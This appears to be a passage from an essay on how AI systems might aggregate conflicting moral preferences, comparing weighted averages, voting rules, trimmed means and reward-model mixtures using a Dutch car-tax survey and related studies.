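In the AI, a class that answers more consistently gets more influence over the decision. One could defend this by arguing that consistent people may have thought harder about the question. But someone who always picks the cheaper policy is also very consistent, and hasn't necessarily thought much.

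The problem probably doesn't change the choice between policies 9 and 11. For policy 9 to win, the want-it-all class's utilities would have to triple, or the efficient class's would have to shrink to less than a fifth of their size. Closer decisions would be easier to change, and the two AIs disagreed only on close decisions.

Existing methods can solve part of this problem. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, a British study of how people value aspects of well-being, warns that ordinary latent-class models can confuse differences in preferences with differences in error, and uses a "scale-adjusted" model that estimates the two separately. Another approach is to divide each class's weights by its weight on tax, which expresses everything in money and cancels the scale. Policy 11 still wins by this measure. The efficient class gains about €785 a year per car owner from policy 11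 instead of policy 9, the financially-driven gain €110, and the want-it-all's lose €113.

Money is a questionable measure of moral value, though, because using it assumes that €300 matters equally to everyone. A class that cares little about tax would then appear to care enormously about everything else. Hess points out that a cost weight close to zero produces very large and unreliable valuations. People who thought that taxes should hardly count when lives are at stake could therefore dominate the calculation.

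Even if researchers measured everyone's consistency perfectly, they would still have to decide how strongly one class's concern for safety counts against another's concern for time. Philosophers face the same problem when they compare moral theories, and a weighted average only works if someone has already solved it.

### Voting instead of averaging

A vote would need less information. In a Borda count, each class ranks the options, and an option gets a point for every option ranked below it, multiplied by the class's share. How strongly anyone feels doesn't affect the score. With only policies 9 and 11 on the ballot, this is a simple majority vote, and policy 9 wins by 65 per cent to 35.

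If all 16 policies are on the ballot, however, policy 11 beats policy 9 by 10.4 points to 9.4, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. The efficient class ranks five other policies between the two, while the want-it-all class ranks none there. The longer ballot therefore partly restores the information about strength of feeling, but only because of which other policies happen to be available.

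Variance normalisation rescales the utilities so that they have the same spread in every class. Across all 16 policies the three classes already have similar spreads, so rescaling changes little and policy 11 wins. If the designer rescales using only the two policies under consideration, every class has the same amount at stake, and policy 9, which the 65 per cent class prefers, wins.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, examined this kind of trade-off in software agents that learn by trial and error. They started from the principle that a theory's influence should depend on the credence in it and not on the scale of its numbers, which they call proportional say. They turned this principle into two voting methods and tested them on simple versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards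 someone else.

In the first method, Nash voting, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the agent multiplies those votes by its credence in the theory. The theories learn to vote strategically. In a single dilemma, a utilitarian and a deontological theory each put all their votes on the action they rank highest, so the theory with more credence wins no matter how many people are on the track. The agent also never chose a compromise that neither theory ranked highest. For a single choice between policies 9 and 11, Nash voting would select the policy the want-it-alls prefer.

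The second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's actual preferences to a common variance and uses them as its votes. This agent did respond to the number of people at risk and did compromise. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, although neither theory would ever have chosen doomsday. Opposing doomsday used up so much of the utilitarian theory's influence that less was left for the real decision.

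They connect these flaws to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no deterministic voting rule can both respect unanimous preferences and remain unaffected by irrelevant options, unless it makes one voter a dictator. The Delft average does both because its weights stay the same whatever is on the ballot, but it must assume that the classes' utilities are comparable. A designer who doubts that assumption has to accept one of the voting flaws instead.

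The choice between voting and averaging matters more than the number of classes. The want-it-all's would win every two-way vote, but the average goes against them in about 8 per cent of random pairs. That is several times the rate at which the three-class and one-class AIs disagree.

### Small classes with extreme weights

Even if utilities are comparable, averaging can let a tiny minority completely control the decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate it with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person. The left-hand room has four registered residents, who have a 50 per cent chance of being home. The robot has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that favours the left-hand room, where it would save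 two people on average. It has 1 per cent credence in a deontological theory with an absolute duty to save the person in plain sight.

| | Utilitarian (credence 0.99) | Deontological (credence 0.01) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because the theory it almost entirely rejects uses much larger numbers. Szabo and colleagues prove that under a weighted average, a theory can determine the decision however small its credence, if its stakes are high enough.

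The method has no built-in protection against a small class with very large weights overriding the others, though this does not happen in the Dutch results, where the three classes have weights of broadly similar size. If the members of a small class never accepted more deaths in return for anything, the model would predict their answers better the larger it made their weight on deaths. The estimated weight would therefore grow without limit unless the analyst capped it, and those few people could impose their prohibition on everyone.

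Szabo and colleagues propose two remedies. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest verdicts on each option, up to a chosen share of the total credence at each end, and averages the rest. With 10 per cent trimming, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. A weighted median goes further and takes the middle verdict, with no more than half the credence on either side. They prove that the median is never fanatical.

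The median has a serious drawback, which "Computer Says I Don't Know" acknowledges. Once one theory has more than half the credence, the others no longer count. In the Dutch study, the median score would always be the want-it-all class's score, so the median would pick policy 9 and the remaining 35 per cent of commuters would have no influence on any decision. This would be a strange result for a method meant to represent moral diversity.

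Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise, but they don't say how much to trim. With 10 per cent trimming, all three Dutch classes are large enough to remain, and policy 11 wins. Trimming 25 per cent removes the efficient class's extreme scores for both policies, so policy 9 wins instead.

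## Whether a population share can stand for moral confidence

Every rule in the previous section that weights the classes, from the plain average to the trimmed mean, uses a class's share of the population as the credence in its moral view. The want-it-all's make up 65 per cent of the commuters, so the AI acts as if their priorities had a 65 per cent chance of being correct.

### Disagreement without doubt

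Two hypothetical societies have to trade off car tax against road deaths. In the divided society, half the people are certain that deaths deserve a weight of 3 and tax a weight of 1, and the other half are just as certain of the reverse. In the doubtful society, everyone gives each of those two views a credence of 0.5.

If the doubtful people maximise expected choice-worthiness, they will all average the two views, and their survey answers will reflect a weight of 2 on each consequence. A latent-class model would then find one class in the doubtful society and two in the divided one. By the paper's definitions, the divided society would therefore get a "morally uncertain" AI even though nobody in it has any doubts, while the doubtful society would get a "morally certain" one.

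The two AIs would still make the same decisions, because averaging the two classes also gives weights of 2 and 2. One could therefore reply that the label doesn't matter. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, gives an everyday parallel. Someone who thinks health and taste both matter will choose meals that do well on both. Someone who thinks only one matters, but isn't sure which, will also choose such meals, because any other meal might do badly on the one that matters.

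Real doubters may follow one view on some questions and the other view on the rest, in which case the model will treat their doubt as random error and shrink their weights. Or each of them may settle on one view for the whole survey, and then they will look exactly like the divided society. To tell doubt from disagreement, researchers would have to ask people how sure they are, and the Dutch survey had no such question. A latent-class model can estimate how likely a given respondent is to belong to each class, but that probability expresses the analyst's uncertainty about the respondent, not the respondent's own moral doubts.

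### Opinions as evidence

Whether a population share can replace a credence depends on why the AI is consulting people. Robinson starts with two simpler disagreements. If two friends disagree about whether the cinema is open, an AI that decides for them should treat their beliefs as evidence, and it can ignore the mistaken friend if it already knows the answer. If they disagree about whether to go skiing or snorkelling, there is no fact to discover, so the AI should look for a fair settlement. Robinson calls the first an epistemic solution and the second a compromise solution, and argues that neither obviously suits moral disagreement. A designer could also apply a moral theory directly and ignore the details of the disagreement, but Robinson considers this implausible unless people agree on the theory, and they often don't.

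Robinson lists the 2021 paper among the epistemic solutions, along with Bogosian's proposal. The best argument for this reading is that a machine has no moral insight of its own, so human judgments are the only evidence it can get. This could be true even if people have no reason to doubt their own views when they meet someone who disagrees, because they may have better access to moral truth than an AI does.

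Evidence doesn't usually produce a credence equal to the population share, however. Suppose 99 people split 64 to 35 on a moral question with two possible answers, which is roughly how the Dutch classes split over policies 9 and 11. Suppose also that the AI starts out undecided and that each person independently has a probability *p* of being right. Bayes' rule then gives these odds that the majority is right:

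$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{64-35}$$

| Chance that each person is right | Credence in the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| 49% | 24% |
| 50.5% | 64% |
| 51% | 76% |
| 60% | 99.999% |

The credence matches the share only if people are correct about 50.5 per cent of the time. Even then, a survey of ten times as many people with the same split would raise the credence to 99.7 per cent without changing the share. People do not form moral views independently, so extra respondents would raise the credence by less than this, but nothing would make it match the share again.

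The AI's moral confidence should equal the population share if exactly one of the 99 people knows the moral truth and the AI has no idea who it is. Few people would defend that assumption as a theory of moral knowledge. But using the share as confidence is at least a cautious rule of thumb, because it stops the AI from becoming almost certain of something just because a large survey leaned that way.

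The majority may also be worse than chance at finding the correct moral theory. Robinson compares this to finding the correct theory of physics, where a popular vote would produce "folk physics". And some of the Dutch answers reflect self-interest, which isn't moral evidence.

### Opinions as claims on a settlement

The method is easier to defend as a compromise. A compromise doesn't require assuming that anyone is right, or even that there is a moral truth. Population share becomes a natural measure of influence, so a class with 22 per cent of the people gets 22 per cent of the weight. Self-interest is also less of a problem, because people are normally allowed to care about their own tax bills when they negotiate a policy.

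On this defence, the AI is no longer uncertain about morality in any ordinary sense, and the philosophy of moral uncertainty can no longer justify its choices. Maximising expected choice-worthiness is a rule for one agent who has doubts, and it doesn't follow that averaging is fair between people who are each certain. Somebody would have to explain to the want-it-all's why a minority with stronger preferences should get policy 11. A fair settlement would also have to include the cyclists and roadside residents whom the survey left out.

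The two readings would also lead designers to update the AI differently. If many tax-minded drivers moved to the Netherlands, a compromise should shift towards them because more people with that view would have to live with the policy, but their arrival would be much weaker evidence that they were right. If one class turned out never to have thought about road safety before, an AI seeking moral truth should discount its answers, while a compromise would normally count its members like everyone else.

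Robinson finds that neither compromise nor epistemic solutions are always better. Both can give everyone a say, and both should keep an AI from making extremely unpopular decisions. She proposes choosing the design with the least moral risk, which depends on how likely it is to get things morally wrong and how much would be lost if it did. A compromise about healthcare based on people's Amazon purchases might be riskier than an epistemic method based on moral philosophers' views, but better information about what people want could reverse that. This is sensible advice, though people who disagree about morality will often disagree about moral risk too. Robinson accepts that designers have to start somewhere. An AI can be unsure whether to require seat belts and still be sure that a compromise is the right way to decide, but if people also disagree about whether to compromise, designers face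 the same problem in choosing a method.

Baum and Slavkovik warn that pooling people's judgments only relocates the moral choices, but they don't reject the practice. They want designers to state their assumptions and leave them open to challenge and revision. The Delft method does rather well by that standard, because anyone can read the three lists of weights and object to one of them, which is much harder with a large neural network.

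Baum and Slavkovik also question whether an AI should always count everyone equally, or combine opinions at all. Some people's experience may give them a special claim to be heard. Some decisions belong to individuals, an idea they take from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who objects to nudity may want a phone that blocks such images, and a phone that followed the national average would override its owner for no good reason. Car tax and road safety are different because a country needs one policy for everybody. A designer who moved the Delft method from transport policy to a personal assistant would first have to ask why other people's classes should have any influence.

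### Credences that change with the situation

In the Dutch study, the shares are the same for every policy. Szabo and Modgil argue in *Accounting for Context* (2025) that fixed shares are too crude. They cite the 2021 paper as an example of using moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups. They also use the proportion of people who favour a theory as its credence, but they would adjust that credence to the circumstances. For example, utilitarianism depends on predicting consequences, so they would give it less weight when a robot has too little time or computing power to predict them well.

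Adjusting credences separately for each action can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory rates one action above another, the combined ranking does too. A weighted average with fixed credences always satisfies this principle.

Szabo and Modgil's example is a firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. Two rooms are burning, and the robot can deal with only one. The left room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, under which each action is judged by its consequences. It has a credence of 0.4 in a two-level utilitarianism, under which the robot follows a rule if there is one and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories favour the left room.

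The robot's computer is too weak to make reliable predictions, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever the theory relies on them. Act utilitarianism relies on predictions for both rooms. The two-level theory relies on them only for the left room, which holds the insulin, because its simple rule about saving lives covers the patient in the right room. For the left room, both credences shrink by the same factor, so they return to 0.6 and 0.4 when the robot rescales them to add up to 1. For the right room, only act utilitarianism's credence shrinks, from 0.6 to 0.06. After rescaling, act utilitarianism has a credence of about 0.13 and the two-level theory about 0.87.

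| | Left: score | Left: credence | Right: score | Right: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes right, although both theories recommend against it. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce this result, and they argue that it isn't a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

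The comparison arguably points the other way. Someone who wanted to know whether Berkeley's departments treated women unfairly would trust the departmental figures over the total, and the equivalent here would be to trust the verdict on which the theories agree. The violation also depends on an odd use of credence. The proportion of people who believe a theory is the same in the left and right rooms, and confidence that the theory is correct should be too. The difference is in how well the robot can work out the theory's verdict. It could account for that within each theory by lowering the insulin's score because the prediction is shaky. If the left room still scored higher under both theories, it would also score higher on average.

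Szabo and Modgil's objection to generic surveys is stronger, because people who rate simplified hypothetical policies have not said how much their priorities should count when forecasts of deaths and injuries are poor.

### Reward models as one-class AIs

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses from those comparisons, and the developers train the language model to earn high scores. The usual formula for the chance that someone prefers response *A* to response *B* is the logit again:

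$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that training a reward model this way amounts to estimating a choice model by maximum likelihood, the method the Delft researchers used. The standard version has one reward function for everybody, so it is a one-class AI. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that one function cannot always summarise the preferences of people who want different things.

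According to the survey, when the people comparing responses disagree, the logit model becomes a hidden rule for settling their disagreement. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem because it has no theory of whose preferences count.

Several researchers now fit more than one set of preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of human types, each with its own weights on the features of a response, and tries to infer a new person's weights from a few of their choices. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a mixture of logit reward models. They proved that when the data come from groups with different preferences, a single logit reward model has an error that remains however flexible the model is.

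They tested the mixture on two collections of rated responses, HelpSteer2 and RPR. These figures show how often each system correctly predicted the preferred response:

| | Single reward model | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |

MiCRo beat the single model by 16 percentage points on RPR and two on HelpSteer2. Its advantage comes partly from extra information. After training on 50 labelled examples for each criterion, it adjusts the mixture using a description of what the user wants. The mixture with fixed weights is closer to the Delft method, and on HelpSteer2 it did slightly worse than the single model. When Shen and colleagues trained the systems on other data and tested them on RPR, MiCRo's lead over the single model fell to between one and four points.

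The "groups" in these tests are also criteria, such as humour, clarity and factual accuracy, not groups of people. The results show that one reward function handles contradictory standards poorly, but they don't show that a population contains a few moral classes, or how much say each should have. MiCRo avoids deciding how much say each should have by giving each user what that user asked for, which a government setting car tax can't do.

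Finding real groups in this kind of data may be hard. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types of the people who made them, and that researchers need rankings of three or more responses. The Delft model had an easier task because it used 16 answers from every respondent and assumed that a few classes each weighed the same four consequences in a simple way. To find moral classes in a reward dataset, a developer would at least need to record which answers came from the same person.

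### An AI that never says "I don't know"

The AI in the 2021 paper always chooses a policy, despite the paper's title. It scores both policies and picks the one with the higher score, however close the scores are and however much the classes disagree.

The classes would make it easy to build an AI that sometimes declines to choose between two policies. It could decline whenever the classes disagree about which policy is better. By the angle formula from the previous section, all three agree on only about 54 per cent of random pairs, so this AI would decline nearly half the time. Or it could decline only when the average overrules the largest class, which happens in about 8 per cent of pairs. Choosing between these rules is another moral decision for the designer, who has to weigh the harm of imposing a disputed policy against the harm of delay, which is usually much greater for a car about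 to crash than for a ministry.

People do decline to choose when they can. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine indecision when two patients need the only available kidney. They took 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, from an earlier study of human participants. They put all 14 cases to each of nine language models 60 times, first with a forced choice and then with the option to flip a coin.

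When they had to choose, people went against the majority in 17 per cent of answers, while each model departed from its own usual choice in only 0.2 to 6 per cent. When they could also flip a coin, people did so across the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it most often, though still much less than people. Wording this option differently, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

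In the forced choices, a 17 per cent minority mostly reflects disagreement between people, and a model that gives the same answer 60 times is behaving much like one person with a settled view. Choosing to flip a coin is a single person's decision, so it comes closer to moral uncertainty, but that person may firmly believe that the two patients have equal claims. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

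Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on choices by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and 10 for testing. With the coin as an option, the best model's accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent, about the same as that of a small neural network trained only on these choices. The models also began to flip coins, but often not in the cases where the person had. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

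A survey in the Delft style could also let commuters answer "I don't know". Researchers could then estimate how often each class is unsure and about which trade-offs, which would give the AI some information about doubt as well as disagreement. Baum and Slavkovik count seeking human input or deferring a decision as part of a machine's moral competence, at least when no option seems permissible. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems show several plausible recommendations and how common each is, and record abstentions for people to review. For policies 9 and 11, the Delft AI could report that 65 per cent of commuters belong to a class that mildly prefers policy 9, that the rest prefer policy 11, some strongly, and that it cannot determine who is right.
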